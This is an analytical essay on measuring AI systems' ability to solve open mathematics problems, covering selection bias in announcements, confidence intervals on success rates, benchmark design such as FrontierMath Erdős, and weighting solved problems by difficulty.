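The objection is right, and it is stronger in mathematics than in most sciences. If a company tests a useless drug in twenty trials and publishes only the one that looks good, that trial is misleading, because chance can produce such a result. But chance practically never produces a correct proof of a difficult theorem, and a verified proof stays correct however many failures the company hides. One of OpenAI's ten August results is a non-sofic group, roughly one that finite permutations can't approximate. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of sofic groups in 1999, and nobody had known whether a non-sofic group existed.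 As SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, OpenAI published Lean proofs of all ten results, and the repository lists no gaps in any of them. The non-sofic group shows that an AI system can answer such a question, however many problems OpenAI tried.

A verified solution sets a lower bound on what the system can do, but the bound on p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is weak. If the solution came from the only attempt, p is at least 5% with 95% confidence. If it was the one success in ten attempts, the bound is 0.5%, and for one success in a hundred it is 0.05%. When the number of attempts is unknown, one can conclude only that p is greater than zero.

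In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao writes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template in which some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some tasks in some fields with "some non-trivial success rate". One solved problem can fill in most of these blanks, but it can't establish the success rate.

A low p can still be useful. If p is 1% and Lean can check the output, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of solving the problem, and nobody has to read the failures. A user with a large budget can therefore make up for a low p by paying for more attempts. But the user needs a rough estimate of p to decide whether that is worth the money, and an announcement of the one successful attempt doesn't provide it.

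The argument also needs a public proof and some confidence about where the ideas came from. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another Millennium problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examined it, so outsiders could not yet use it as evidence of ability. OpenAI's September solution to a Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow has both a written proof and a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. An academic working with an Anthropic researcher also suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If he were right, the solution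 would still be correct but would be weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself.

One solved problem is little help in predicting whether AI will solve the next. Tao told Patel that he expected AI systems to solve a few of the hundreds of prestigious open problems by finding an approach everyone had missed, and to get a lot of publicity for it. He expected mathematicians to then try the same tools on their own favourite problems and mostly fail. He said this before the famous solutions of the summer, and the 1–2% success rate he expected may already be too low. But his reasoning holds for any success rate well below 100%, because announcements leave out the mathematicians who tried and gave up.

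The date of a first solution also doesn't show when the ability appeared. Suppose a system has had a constant 0.1% chance per attempt of solving a famous problem since 2025. Ten attempts in 2025 would have had a 1% chance of producing a solution, and 1,000 attempts in 2026 would have a 63% chance. The first solution would then probably come in 2026 and look like a new ability, although the system was just as capable in 2025.

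## Success rates on problem sets fixed in advance

If researchers publish a list of problems before running any system and then report the outcome for every problem, no failures go unreported. The list also gives the total number of problems attempted, which most announcements omit. The success rate still depends on the number of attempts per problem, the budget, the amount of human help, the test of correctness and the rule for stopping. Changing any of these after seeing the results can raise the rate as much as using a better model would.

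### What to settle before the first attempt

A list drawn up in advance can still favour a system, especially if the system wrote it. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. It made the list on 12 August 2026 and estimated at least a 50% chance of solving each one. The main analysis covers the 87 that were clearly stated and still open that day. Nine of these ended with a proof or counterexample in Lean, a per-problem success rate of 10% (95% confidence interval 5% to 19%). If the estimates had been accurate, the model would have solved at least 43 on average. The 10% rate applies only to problems that the model rated as promising, and the list excluded famous ones.

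The number of attempts matters because successive runs solve different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compares two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 48 very hard problems with known answers. Each run solved six problems (13%), but together they solved eight (17%). Pooling different models raises the figure further. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, the share of problems that GPT-5 solved at least once in 32 runs appeared to level off below 50%. The share solved by at least one model in at least one run was 57%, but this combined figure does not describe any system that anyone could use.

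Somebody also has to decide in advance when to stop trying. Suppose a team keeps attempting one problem until a system solves it, and then reports one success in K attempts. A lucky success on the first attempt counts as a rate of 100%, and such cases pull up the average:

average reported rate = p/(1 − p) × ln(1/p)

If a team makes independent attempts at a problem until one succeeds, then reports one success divided by the number of attempts, the reported rate averages 4.7% when the true solve probability is 1%. If the team chooses the number of attempts beforehand and reports all of them, the average equals the true probability.

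Human help includes the wording of the prompt. Price and Barreto found that GPT-5.2 did better when they didn't tell it that a problem was unsolved. OpenAI seems to have had a similar concern, since its prompt for the October results, quoted in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". The test of correctness can change a score even more. In Aletheia's run over 700 problems, 212 solutions passed the system's own verifier, 63 were technically correct and 13 answered the question Erdős intended.

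### How FrontierMath Erdős works

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, fixes all of these. Epoch AI explains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the most impressive AI results in mathematics had come from inside companies that disclosed little about their experiments.

Bloom picked the problems from the 652 then open on his site, without a target number or an upper limit on difficulty. He also chose them so that solving one shouldn't immediately solve another. But seven concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and one new idea could conceivably settle all seven.

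The 68 conjectures cover 65 problems, partly because three of the conjectures concern the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. It asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, unless the usual axioms leave it undecided. Each of these three conjectures gives a different value, so a proof of one would disprove the other two.

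Fifty of the Lean statements came from Formal Conjectures. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems. When a problem contained several questions, as #138 did, he chose the one that best captured the problem's spirit, usually the hardest.

The system receives the Lean statement of a problem and must prove either the statement or its negation. It works alone and without internet access, using a command line, Lean and its library, computer algebra software, and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It can hand parts of the work to copies of itself and check how much money and time remain. Each problem gets one attempt, which ends when Comparator accepts a proof or when the system has used $300 or 72 hours of working time.

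Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Alpöge had credited Claude Fable 5 with the Jacobian counterexample six weeks earlier, so a model can be credited with a famous result and still resolve none of the problems on a list that someone else chose.

One of the two solutions was a disproof of #74. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that joined points always differ. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi asked about graphs in which any n points can be made two-colourable by deleting at most f(n) edges. They suspected that the chromatic number could be infinite however slowly f grows. Adamczewski and Bloom outline GPT-6 Astra's argument that three colours are enough if f grows slowly enough. The argument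 is to delete a few edges at a time, removing longer and longer odd cycles, until two colours suffice, and then to put the edges back in stages, using the third colour in carefully controlled places wherever joined points would otherwise match.

The other solution was a proof of #126, which concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of n whole numbers. The conjecture was that the smallest possible number of such primes grows faster than log n.

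### The price of a token

The benchmark run originally produced a third solution. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Adamczewski and Bloom measured its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, so an attempt that stopped at a measured $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572.

They corrected for this by recalculating every cost at the real prices and counting only solutions that cost at most $300. The solutions to #74 ($218) and #126 ($247) still counted, but the disproof of #1 ($405) did not. No other result changed, because an attempt that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with the smaller one. The correction is imperfect because the model paced its work using a tool that overstated the money left. When the model had spent $300, the tool still showed about $140 left.

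Problem 1 is to determine how large the biggest of n positive whole numbers must be if all their subsets have different sums. The powers of two show that 2^(n − 1) is large enough, and Tom Bohman had reduced this to about 0.22 × 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the biggest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, but GPT-6 Astra's counterexample shows that no such fraction exists. The benchmark score excludes this problem, probably the oldest of the open Erdős problems, because of a $105 difference.

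A budget in dollars doesn't fix the amount of computation. If OpenAI halved its prices, the same model could do the same work on #1 for about $200, and its score would rise from 2 to 3. This is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to show what a given sum can buy, but someone who wants to know whether models are getting better at mathematics also needs the number of tokens.

### More attempts with more money

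Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with the same version of GPT-6 Astra, mostly to see what it could solve. They varied the agent's set-up, allowed larger budgets and tried some problems more often than others, so they don't treat the results as a benchmark score. Counting every attempt, GPT-6 Astra resolved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successes | Cost of each success |
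|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

From these costs one can estimate how the score would change with the limit on each attempt. At $100, two of the six attempts on #74 would have succeeded and nothing else would. Adding the success rates for the individual problems gives the number of conjectures that one attempt at each would solve on average:

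| Limit per attempt | Expected number solved out of 68 |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 |
| $200 | 1.2 |
| $300 | 2.0 |
| $650 | 2.9 |
| $1,400 | 3.2 |

The estimate assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a lower spending limit. The last two figures may be too low, because some of the failed attempts may have had less money than the limit in that row. Even so, at $100 the most likely score for the strongest of the five models would have been zero, the same as the others got.

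### Two costs per solution

At $300 an attempt, the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two solutions. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures resolved.

The second figure is higher because most of the additional money went on problems that GPT-6 Astra never solved. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2% of the money. The original run had already disproved #1, though over budget, so the additional attempts resolved only two new conjectures, #548 and #571. The original run had actually used about $37,000, because its failed attempts cost more than $300 each. That leaves more than $180,000 for the additional attempts, or over $90,000 per new conjecture. Some of that money also went on solving problems again that the model had already solved, which shows how reliable it was.

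The $10,000 and $44,000 figures are not the price of solving a problem the user chooses. Solving #74 would cost about $160, the average cost of six successful attempts. For the 56 conjectures on which 172 attempts produced nothing, nobody knows whether this model could find a solution at any price.

### The uncertainty in 2 out of 68

Solving 2 out of 68 problems is a success rate of 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10% by the usual exact method. If the true rate were 0.36%, a run of 68 problems would produce two or more solutions only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 10.2%, the run would produce two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. At $300 an attempt, the cost per solution could therefore be anything from about $2,900 to $83,000.

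For a model that solved none of the 68 problems, the interval runs from zero to about 5.3%, the rate p at which (1 − p)^68 = 0.025. This interval includes GPT-6 Astra's 2.9%. A model with a true success rate of 2.9% would solve none of the problems about 13% of the time.

All five models attempted the same problems, so one can compare them in pairs, using only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 differ on two problems, both of which Astra solved. If the models were equally good, each of these problems would be equally likely to go to either model, so the same model would solve both half the time (p = 0.5). Astra would need to lead by at least six problems to none for this test to give a p-value below 0.05.

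The repeated attempts give much stronger evidence about the two solved problems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all five further attempts on #74, not counting the original success, which is the reason for looking at that problem. The other four models made one attempt each, and all failed. If all nine attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the chance that the five successes would all be GPT-6 Astra's would have been 1 in 126. The further attempts had larger budgets, but every success on #74 cost less than $300.

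GPT-6 Astra is therefore almost certainly better at #74 than the other models are as a group, and it would probably score 2 again if somebody reran the benchmark. The interval is wide because the same model might do better or worse on another 68 hard problems, and further attempts on the same list can't show how it would do on new ones. The interval also treats the 68 as a random sample from a larger collection, although Bloom chose his favourites. Overlaps among the Sidon problems make the interval somewhat too narrow.

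### Why older models score zero

Bloom could choose only from problems still open in August 2026. By then, people had been trying AI systems on the problems listed on his site for most of a year, sometimes on all of them at once, and models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were already in use. If one of those models could easily solve a problem, there is a good chance that somebody had already used it to do so, which would have made the problem ineligible.

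Suppose an older model can solve 5 problems out of 100, and a newer one can solve the same 5 and 3 others. On the full list, the score rises from 5 to 8. If users of the older model have already published its 5 solutions and a benchmark includes only the remaining 95 problems, the older model scores 0 and the newer one scores 3, so the newer model seems to have an ability that the older one lacked completely. It is unclear how much this matters for FrontierMath Erdős, because Bloom thinks AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre by then. The effect also applies to GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI had used an internal version of it to solve #146 and #183 a month earlier.

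Protecting against contamination could later bring back the same bias. Once a solution is published, it can enter the training data of future models. Adamczewski and Bloom propose removing any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. Removing the 17 problems solved by the end of October would leave 51. Both of GPT-6 Astra's benchmark solutions are among the 17, so it would score 0 out of 51 whatever its real ability. A newer model that solved two of the 51 would then appear to be a large advance over a model that had solved none.

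As of 29 October, the full list of 68 was still a fair comparison. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, no model that the organisation had evaluated had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, which predates all the solutions. Epoch AI also points out that failures remain informative after contamination, because failing to solve a problem whose solution may be in the training data counts against a model.

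Bloom published his list a month before OpenAI's October release, so OpenAI couldn't affect which problems were on it, and this makes the list useful for judging the release. OpenAI's model solved at most 17 of the 68 problems (25%), and fewer if some of the 17 were solved only by others. The 25% isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3%, because OpenAI didn't work under Epoch AI's limits of one attempt, $300 and a Lean proof for every success, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the 68 were among its 4,000 problems.

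### Proofs that are too long for Lean

Requiring a Lean proof makes the test of correctness reliable, but it means that a system has to formalize a proof as well as find it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the disproof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalized. A system that found the same disproof in a FrontierMath Erdős attempt would almost certainly have run out of money before finishing the code, and scored zero.

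The largest result so far came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the Lean proof is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed its validity the next day with several checkers. Benchmarks with a limit of $300 per problem can't register achievements of this size or measure what a specialist and a model can do together.

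The format also gives no credit for partial answers. A mathematician might show that one of the conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. Other mathematicians would often accept that as a sufficient answer for now, but Comparator would reject it.

### Problems whose answers are known but unpublished

First Proof avoids the difficulty of judging open problems by using problems that are already solved. Mathematicians contribute questions from their own research for which they have a short proof never published or posted online. A model can't have seen the proof in training, and the organisers know that each problem has a solution and roughly how hard it is.

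For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves on ten problems. Thirty expert referees assessed the 39 resulting submissions, two or three to each, without knowing who had written them. They considered novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions as a journal would. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

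Counting a problem as solved when at least one of four systems passes it gives a best-of-four result. If each system had an independent 40% chance of passing a problem, at least one would pass 87% of the time, and a reader could easily mistake that 87% for a single system's success rate. In this case the difference was small. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model answered six or seven of the ten questions correctly, so the other three systems together added at most one. With only ten problems, the 95% interval for a score of seven runs from 35% to 93%.

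The high scores don't mean that the models were close to solving most open problems. A problem that one mathematician solved with a short proof in the normal course of research is easier than a conjecture that many specialists have failed to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom doubt that problems with such short proofs are still hard enough to test the strongest systems. Repeating the test also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to grade every new system's answers by hand.

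### Problems that may have no solution

Epoch AI's earlier benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, has 50 problems, and a similar benchmark, HorizonMath, has 101. Both use open problems whose solution is a concrete object that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. In HorizonMath, the object is an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, a better solution to an optimization problem, or a construction that may or may not exist.

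The checks are less conclusive than a Lean proof. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it agrees with the known decimals to high precision, and uses a language model to reject answers that simply contain the decimals. The HorizonMath paper describes accepted formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven". Epoch AI needs a separate checking program for every problem, and in July 2026 it removed two problems because their programs weren't reliable enough at recognising correct solutions.

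A program of this kind can only confirm that a submitted object works, so no submission can pass if no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* are unsolvable in this sense, which would put the highest possible score between 30 and 45 out of 50.

This cap doesn't affect which of two models scores higher, but it makes scores understate the share of solvable problems a model has solved. A system that solved 15 problems would have solved 30% of the list but between 33% and 50% of the solvable problems. Of the 35 left, between 5 and 20 would be impossible. Scores would level off near the cap even if models kept improving at the same speed, and an observer couldn't tell whether the models had stopped improving or had run out of solvable problems. In FrontierMath Erdős, a system can solve a false conjecture by proving its negation,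 so only a conjecture that can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms would be impossible.

The first AI solution in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* also shows why it helps to run several models on the same problem. Barreto and Price obtained it from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then gave the problem to other models under its own conditions, and *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved it at least some of the time. A list of announcements would show only GPT-5.4 Pro's solution, even though at least three other models could solve the problem.

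### Many conjectures of uncertain importance

Adamczewski's OEIS Open gives far more precise results than Bloom's list because it contains 492 conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of them, or 30%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 34%. DeepMind's agent resolved 44. Even if the two systems solved no conjectures in common, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million times. A result of two against none on Bloom's list provides almost no evidence about the difference between two models.

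Nobody has judged whether the OEIS conjectures matter, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe the conjectures' mathematical significance as uncertain. Some may be observations that a contributor noted down without trying to prove them, so a high success rate may show mainly that the system is good at problems few people have attempted. Bloom meant his list to avoid this, but he found only 68 problems he wanted to include, and the models solved so few of them that the result is imprecise.

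| Problem set | Size | Who chose the problems | Test of correctness | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | Bloom | Lean proof or disproof | Results too long to formalize for $300, partial answers, most fields outside Erdős's interests |
| First Proof, second batch | 10 | Mathematicians, from their own research | Expert referees | Open problems, long proofs |
| *FrontierMath: Open Problems* | 50 | Working mathematicians | A separate program for each problem | General statements, proofs that no solution exists |
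| HorizonMath | 101 | Its makers, from three classes of problem | Numerical or computational check | General statements, proofs of the accepted formulas |
| OEIS Open | 492 | Gemini, from an online encyclopedia | Lean proof or disproof | Any judgement of importance |

All five sets also pose questions that someone else has already stated precisely, so their success rates don't measure how well a system finds the right statement to prove. Litt writes that in his own research, discovering the right statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

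## Weighting solved problems by difficulty

Scores on these problem sets and counts of announced solutions both give one point per solved problem. Erdős problem 652, which follows immediately from a 1998 theorem, therefore counts as much as the unit distance conjecture.

A *weighted count* gives different problems different numbers of points:

weighted count = Σ w

The sum is over the solved problems, and w is the weight someone assigned to each. If every w is 1, the sum is the plain count.

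### How far the result depends on the weights

Suppose AI systems solve 20 minor problems and no major ones in one year, then 8 minor and 2 major ones in the next. If a minor problem has weight 1 and a major one has weight m, the second year's total is 8 + 2m.

| Weight of a major problem | First year | Second year | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | Down by half |
| 3 | 20 | 14 | Down 30% |
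| 6 | 20 | 20 | None |
| 10 | 20 | 28 | Up 40% |
| 100 | 20 | 208 | Up more than tenfold |

Progress slowed if a major problem counts as five minor ones, but sped up if it counts as seven. A weighted count is most convincing when the choice of weights hardly affects the conclusion. If the systems had solved 20 minor and 2 major problems in the second year, the total would have risen under any positive weights.

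Large weights also make the total depend on luck. With m = 100, two problems account for 200 of the second year's 208 points. If the systems solve two major problems a year on average, they will solve none in about 14% of years, and the total in those years would be near 8.

Partial solutions need weights as well. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the 372 problems in its October release fully and special cases of another 27%. The number of solved problems is about 234 if special cases get no weight and about 335 if they get full weight.

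A weight can stand for importance (how much mathematics gains from the solution) or for difficulty (how much ability the solution required). Only difficulty bears directly on capability, but most available ratings mix the two.

### Erdős's prizes

Erdős offered money for many of his problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write that the amount reflected his view of a problem's importance, its difficulty or both. The prizes have advantages as weights because one person who knew the problems well set them all, before anybody had a solution.

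A count weighted by prize money would ignore the many important problems that have no prize. Some prizes also depend on which answer is proved. The $100 prize for problem 183 was for a proof that a certain limit is finite, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's proof that the limit is infinite should receive that weight. The amounts date from different decades, and nobody has revised them since Erdős died in 1996, although later work may have made some problems much easier.

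Prizes from different sponsors aren't on a common scale. A Millennium problem carries a $1 million prize, so weighting by prize money would make the Navier–Stokes solution count as much as 10,000 solutions like the one to #183. It would also give all seven Millennium problems the same weight, even if some are much harder than others.

### Human working time and earlier attempts

The time needed to solve a problem is a more direct measure of its difficulty. For the January 2026 pilot of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed problems to guess how long the person most capable of solving each one would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. The answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

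The question is well designed because it separates difficulty from neglect, but the answers are much less reliable. Contributors stressed that their guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise", though Epoch AI thinks the wide range carries some information. Even if every range were right, a problem in the top group could deserve between 39 times (three years against four weeks) and 520 times (ten years against one week) the weight of one in the bottom group.

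Difficulty estimates are firmer for problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) estimates that a typical question in the original FrontierMath benchmark takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. The person who wrote such a question has a solution to judge by, whereas an estimate for an open problem includes a guess about what the solution will look like.

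Human time may also be a poor guide to what is hard for an AI system. OpenAI's October results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, although they include problems that had stumped specialists for decades. Weights in human hours are better suited to estimating how much human work the solutions would have taken.

The contributors also estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. These estimates have the same weaknesses as other measures of prior attention, and a problem's weight shouldn't rise in proportion to them. In the invented collection of easy and hard problems used earlier to explain neglect, 97% of the problems still open after ten failed attempts are hard. Another 65 failures would raise that share only to nearly 100%, but would make a proportional weight 7.5 times as large.

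### The journal that would publish a human solution

Bloom's test for his 68 conjectures was whether a human solution, positive or negative, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Mathematicians regularly make this kind of judgement as referees. Because the test covers both possible answers, it avoids the difficulty with the prize for #183. Bloom made the judgement himself in August 2026, before any of the 68 had a known solution, and calls it very personal and subjective.

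The test is a threshold, so all 68 conjectures have the same weight. One could turn it into a scale by asking which journal would take the paper. According to Epoch AI, Will Brian, who contributed the first *FrontierMath: Open Problems* question that an AI system solved, had predicted that a solution would suit a standard specialist journal. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the disproof of the unit distance conjecture to the Annals of Mathematics, but he made that judgment after reading it.

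However, journals judge a paper on its method as well as the question it answers. Referees may value a new technique that others can use more highly than a short construction that settles the same question. A judgement made before a problem is solved therefore has to assume something about the solution. Bloom, for example, expects that most solutions to his problems would contain important new ideas.

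### The tiers in FrontierMath: Open Problems

*FrontierMath: Open Problems* has the most explicit scheme. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers, which are meant to capture the significance of a solution. Contributors rated their own problems in the January pilot, and an editorial board of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, has since reviewed submissions. The examples below come from the pilot.

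| Tier | Definition, in short | Example | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | At least ten years old; at least two independent teams have worked on it | Brian's problem about hypergraphs | GPT-5.4 Pro solved it; Epoch AI later removed it |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher would be happy if this were their typical output | Surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points | Epoch AI removed it because the checking program was unreliable |
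| Major Advance | The typical person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial with the symmetry group M₂₃ | People working with AI solved it |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know | An algorithm that recognises knots with unknotting number one | Epoch AI removed it because the checking program was unreliable |

AI had solved three problems in the benchmark by the end of July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At least one problem solved that month was a Solid Result, a question about the 2-adic absolute Galois group that David Turturean answered mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro.

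The M₂₃ problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries. M₂₃ was the last of the sporadic groups, the exceptional building blocks of finite symmetry, for which nobody had such a polynomial. A team solved the problem in August with help from AI. According to the change log on Epoch AI's *open problems* page, a team member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and it suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. The way credit is assigned can therefore determine whether a Major Advance is included in AI's weighted count.

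Epoch AI sensibly doesn't assign numbers to the tiers or report a percentage score. The tiers are ordered, but they don't show how many Solid Results equal a Breakthrough. It is safer to report how many problems AI systems have solved in each tier.

The tiers also measure significance, which people easily confuse with difficulty. Romik's commentary, for instance, refers to the benchmark's highest "difficulty classification". OpenAI's October release is some evidence that the two can differ a lot. Leech and colleagues report that it includes 90 of the problems in an AI-generated list of the "top 500" open problems in all of mathematics. At most 500 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI tried can have been on that list, so the model solved at least 18% of the top problems it tried and at most 8% of the others (282 of 3,500). OpenAI may have solved minor problems that it left out of the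 release, which would narrow the gap. But if importance were a good measure of difficulty, the model should have solved a smaller share of the top problems than of the others.

HorizonMath has levels that are closer to difficulty. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, describe four, which they assigned themselves to the 113 problems in the benchmark's current version:

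- Level 0 problems already have known solutions and serve for calibration.
- Level 1 problems are probably solvable with known techniques or near-term capabilities.
- Level 2 problems need significant new insights.
- Level 3 problems are ones whose solutions would count as major breakthroughs.

The last definition switches from difficulty to importance. Wang and colleagues say that the levels aren't objective and offer them only as a guide.

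### Ratings made after the solution is known

Epoch AI describes its benchmark as essentially a "preregistration" of how interesting the problems are, like the plan medical researchers file before a trial. When two tiers seemed plausible, the raters chose the lower one to avoid downgrading a problem after somebody had solved it. Epoch AI also listed in advance circumstances that would make a solution less impressive, such as an existing result that already contained most of the solution, or a month of brute-force search on a supercomputer.

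Epoch AI has still removed problems from the benchmark after including them. In July, it removed Brian's problem, four months after the AI solution, because it had concluded that the problem didn't meet the minimum bar for notability. The decision may have had nothing to do with the solution, since Brian and Paul Larson posed the problem in 2019 and the benchmark now requires problems to be at least ten years old. But removing a solved problem for any reason makes the list show less AI progress.

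Seeing a solution can make people underrate or overrate a problem's difficulty. A short proof makes the question look easy, although finding the proof may have been hard. A spectacular result can make people overrate the work behind it. The best example is the October proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a sliver that gets thinner as the imaginary part grows. Opinions of the proof differed within days of its release. thezvi quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who thought that a human would get an instant Fields Medal for it. Leech and colleagues quote another commentator who saw "nothing much" original in it, and they point out that the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

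An advance rating might not have helped here, because such ratings cover only questions that somebody thought to ask, and probably nobody would have listed this result as a separate problem. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

People may also conclude that a problem was easy because weaker models solve it later. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a comment saying that, after OpenAI's August announcement, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved in their ordinary chat interfaces that non-sofic groups exist. This suggests that the older models already had the ability and nobody had asked them the right question. But by then it was public knowledge that a language model could solve the problem, and what the answer was. Before August, a user would have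 had to pick the problem out of hundreds that the same models couldn't solve.

Re-rating only the solved problems distorts success rates, even if every new rating is correct. Suppose experts rate 100 problems as hard, but 20 are easier than they look. If an AI system has a 30% chance of solving each of those 20 and a 1% chance of solving each of the other 80, it should solve about seven problems, six of them from the misjudged 20.

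| Treatment of the ratings | Success rate on "easy" problems | Success rate on "hard" problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings from the start | 30% | 1% |
| Original ratings kept | None rated easy | 6.8% |
| The six solved easy problems downgraded afterwards | 100% | 0.9% |

In the last row, the easy class contains only solved problems, and the 14 easy problems that the system failed to solve are still in the hard class. If experts keep re-rating solved problems as easy, AI will seem never to solve a hard problem. The 6.8% is usable because it is the success rate on problems that experts rated as hard in advance, and a later system can try a similar list.

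Some judgments about a problem have to wait until it is solved. In the editorial board's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Litt writes that for many of the problems you can tell only in retrospect whether a model did something new or just scaled up existing ideas. Bloom expects to change his mind about the difficulty of some problems if their solutions turn out to be simple, and says the importance of a solution can take years or decades to become clear. Both are right about how to judge mathematics, and their later opinions should go in a second column beside the original rating.

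### Comparing systems within difficulty classes

Ratings can be useful without any weights for importance. One can sort the problems into difficulty classes and compare success rates within each class. In this invented example, two systems make one attempt at each of 1,000 problems:

| | Easy problems tried | Success rate | Hard problems tried | Success rate | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
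| System A | 900 | 5% | 100 | 0.5% | 45.5 |
| System B | 200 | 8% | 800 | 1% | 24 |

System A solves nearly twice as many problems, but system B is better in both classes. A's total is higher only because most of its problems were easy. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Standardization* removes it by applying each system's success rates to the same mix of problems:

standardized rate = Σ (share of the class in the standard mix) × (success rate in the class)

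On a mix of half easy and half hard problems, system A scores 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 2.75%, and system B scores 4.5%. Because B does better on both easy and hard problems, it scores higher on any mix.

The standardized rate is a weighted count of solved problems. Each problem's weight is its class's share of the standard mix divided by the number of problems the system tried in that class. A solved hard problem counts as much as nine easy ones for system A, which tried few hard problems, but only a quarter as much as an easy one for system B, which tried many. Calculating these weights requires a record of the failures in each class, but no expert judgment of how much a hard problem should count.

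When each system is better in one class, the mix of easy and hard problems can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose system C solves 4% of easy problems and 2% of hard ones. It beats A on the even mix, 3% to 2.75%, but A is ahead whenever easy problems make up more than 60% of the standard list. In such cases, giving the rates for each class is better than combining them.

Standardization corrects for the mix of problems but can't make up for a lack of data on the hard ones. System A has a 61% chance of solving none of its 100 hard problems, and if it solves none, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still reaches 3.6%, well above B's 1%. Even if the observed rates matched the true ones exactly, B's lead on the even mix would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which isn't strong evidence.

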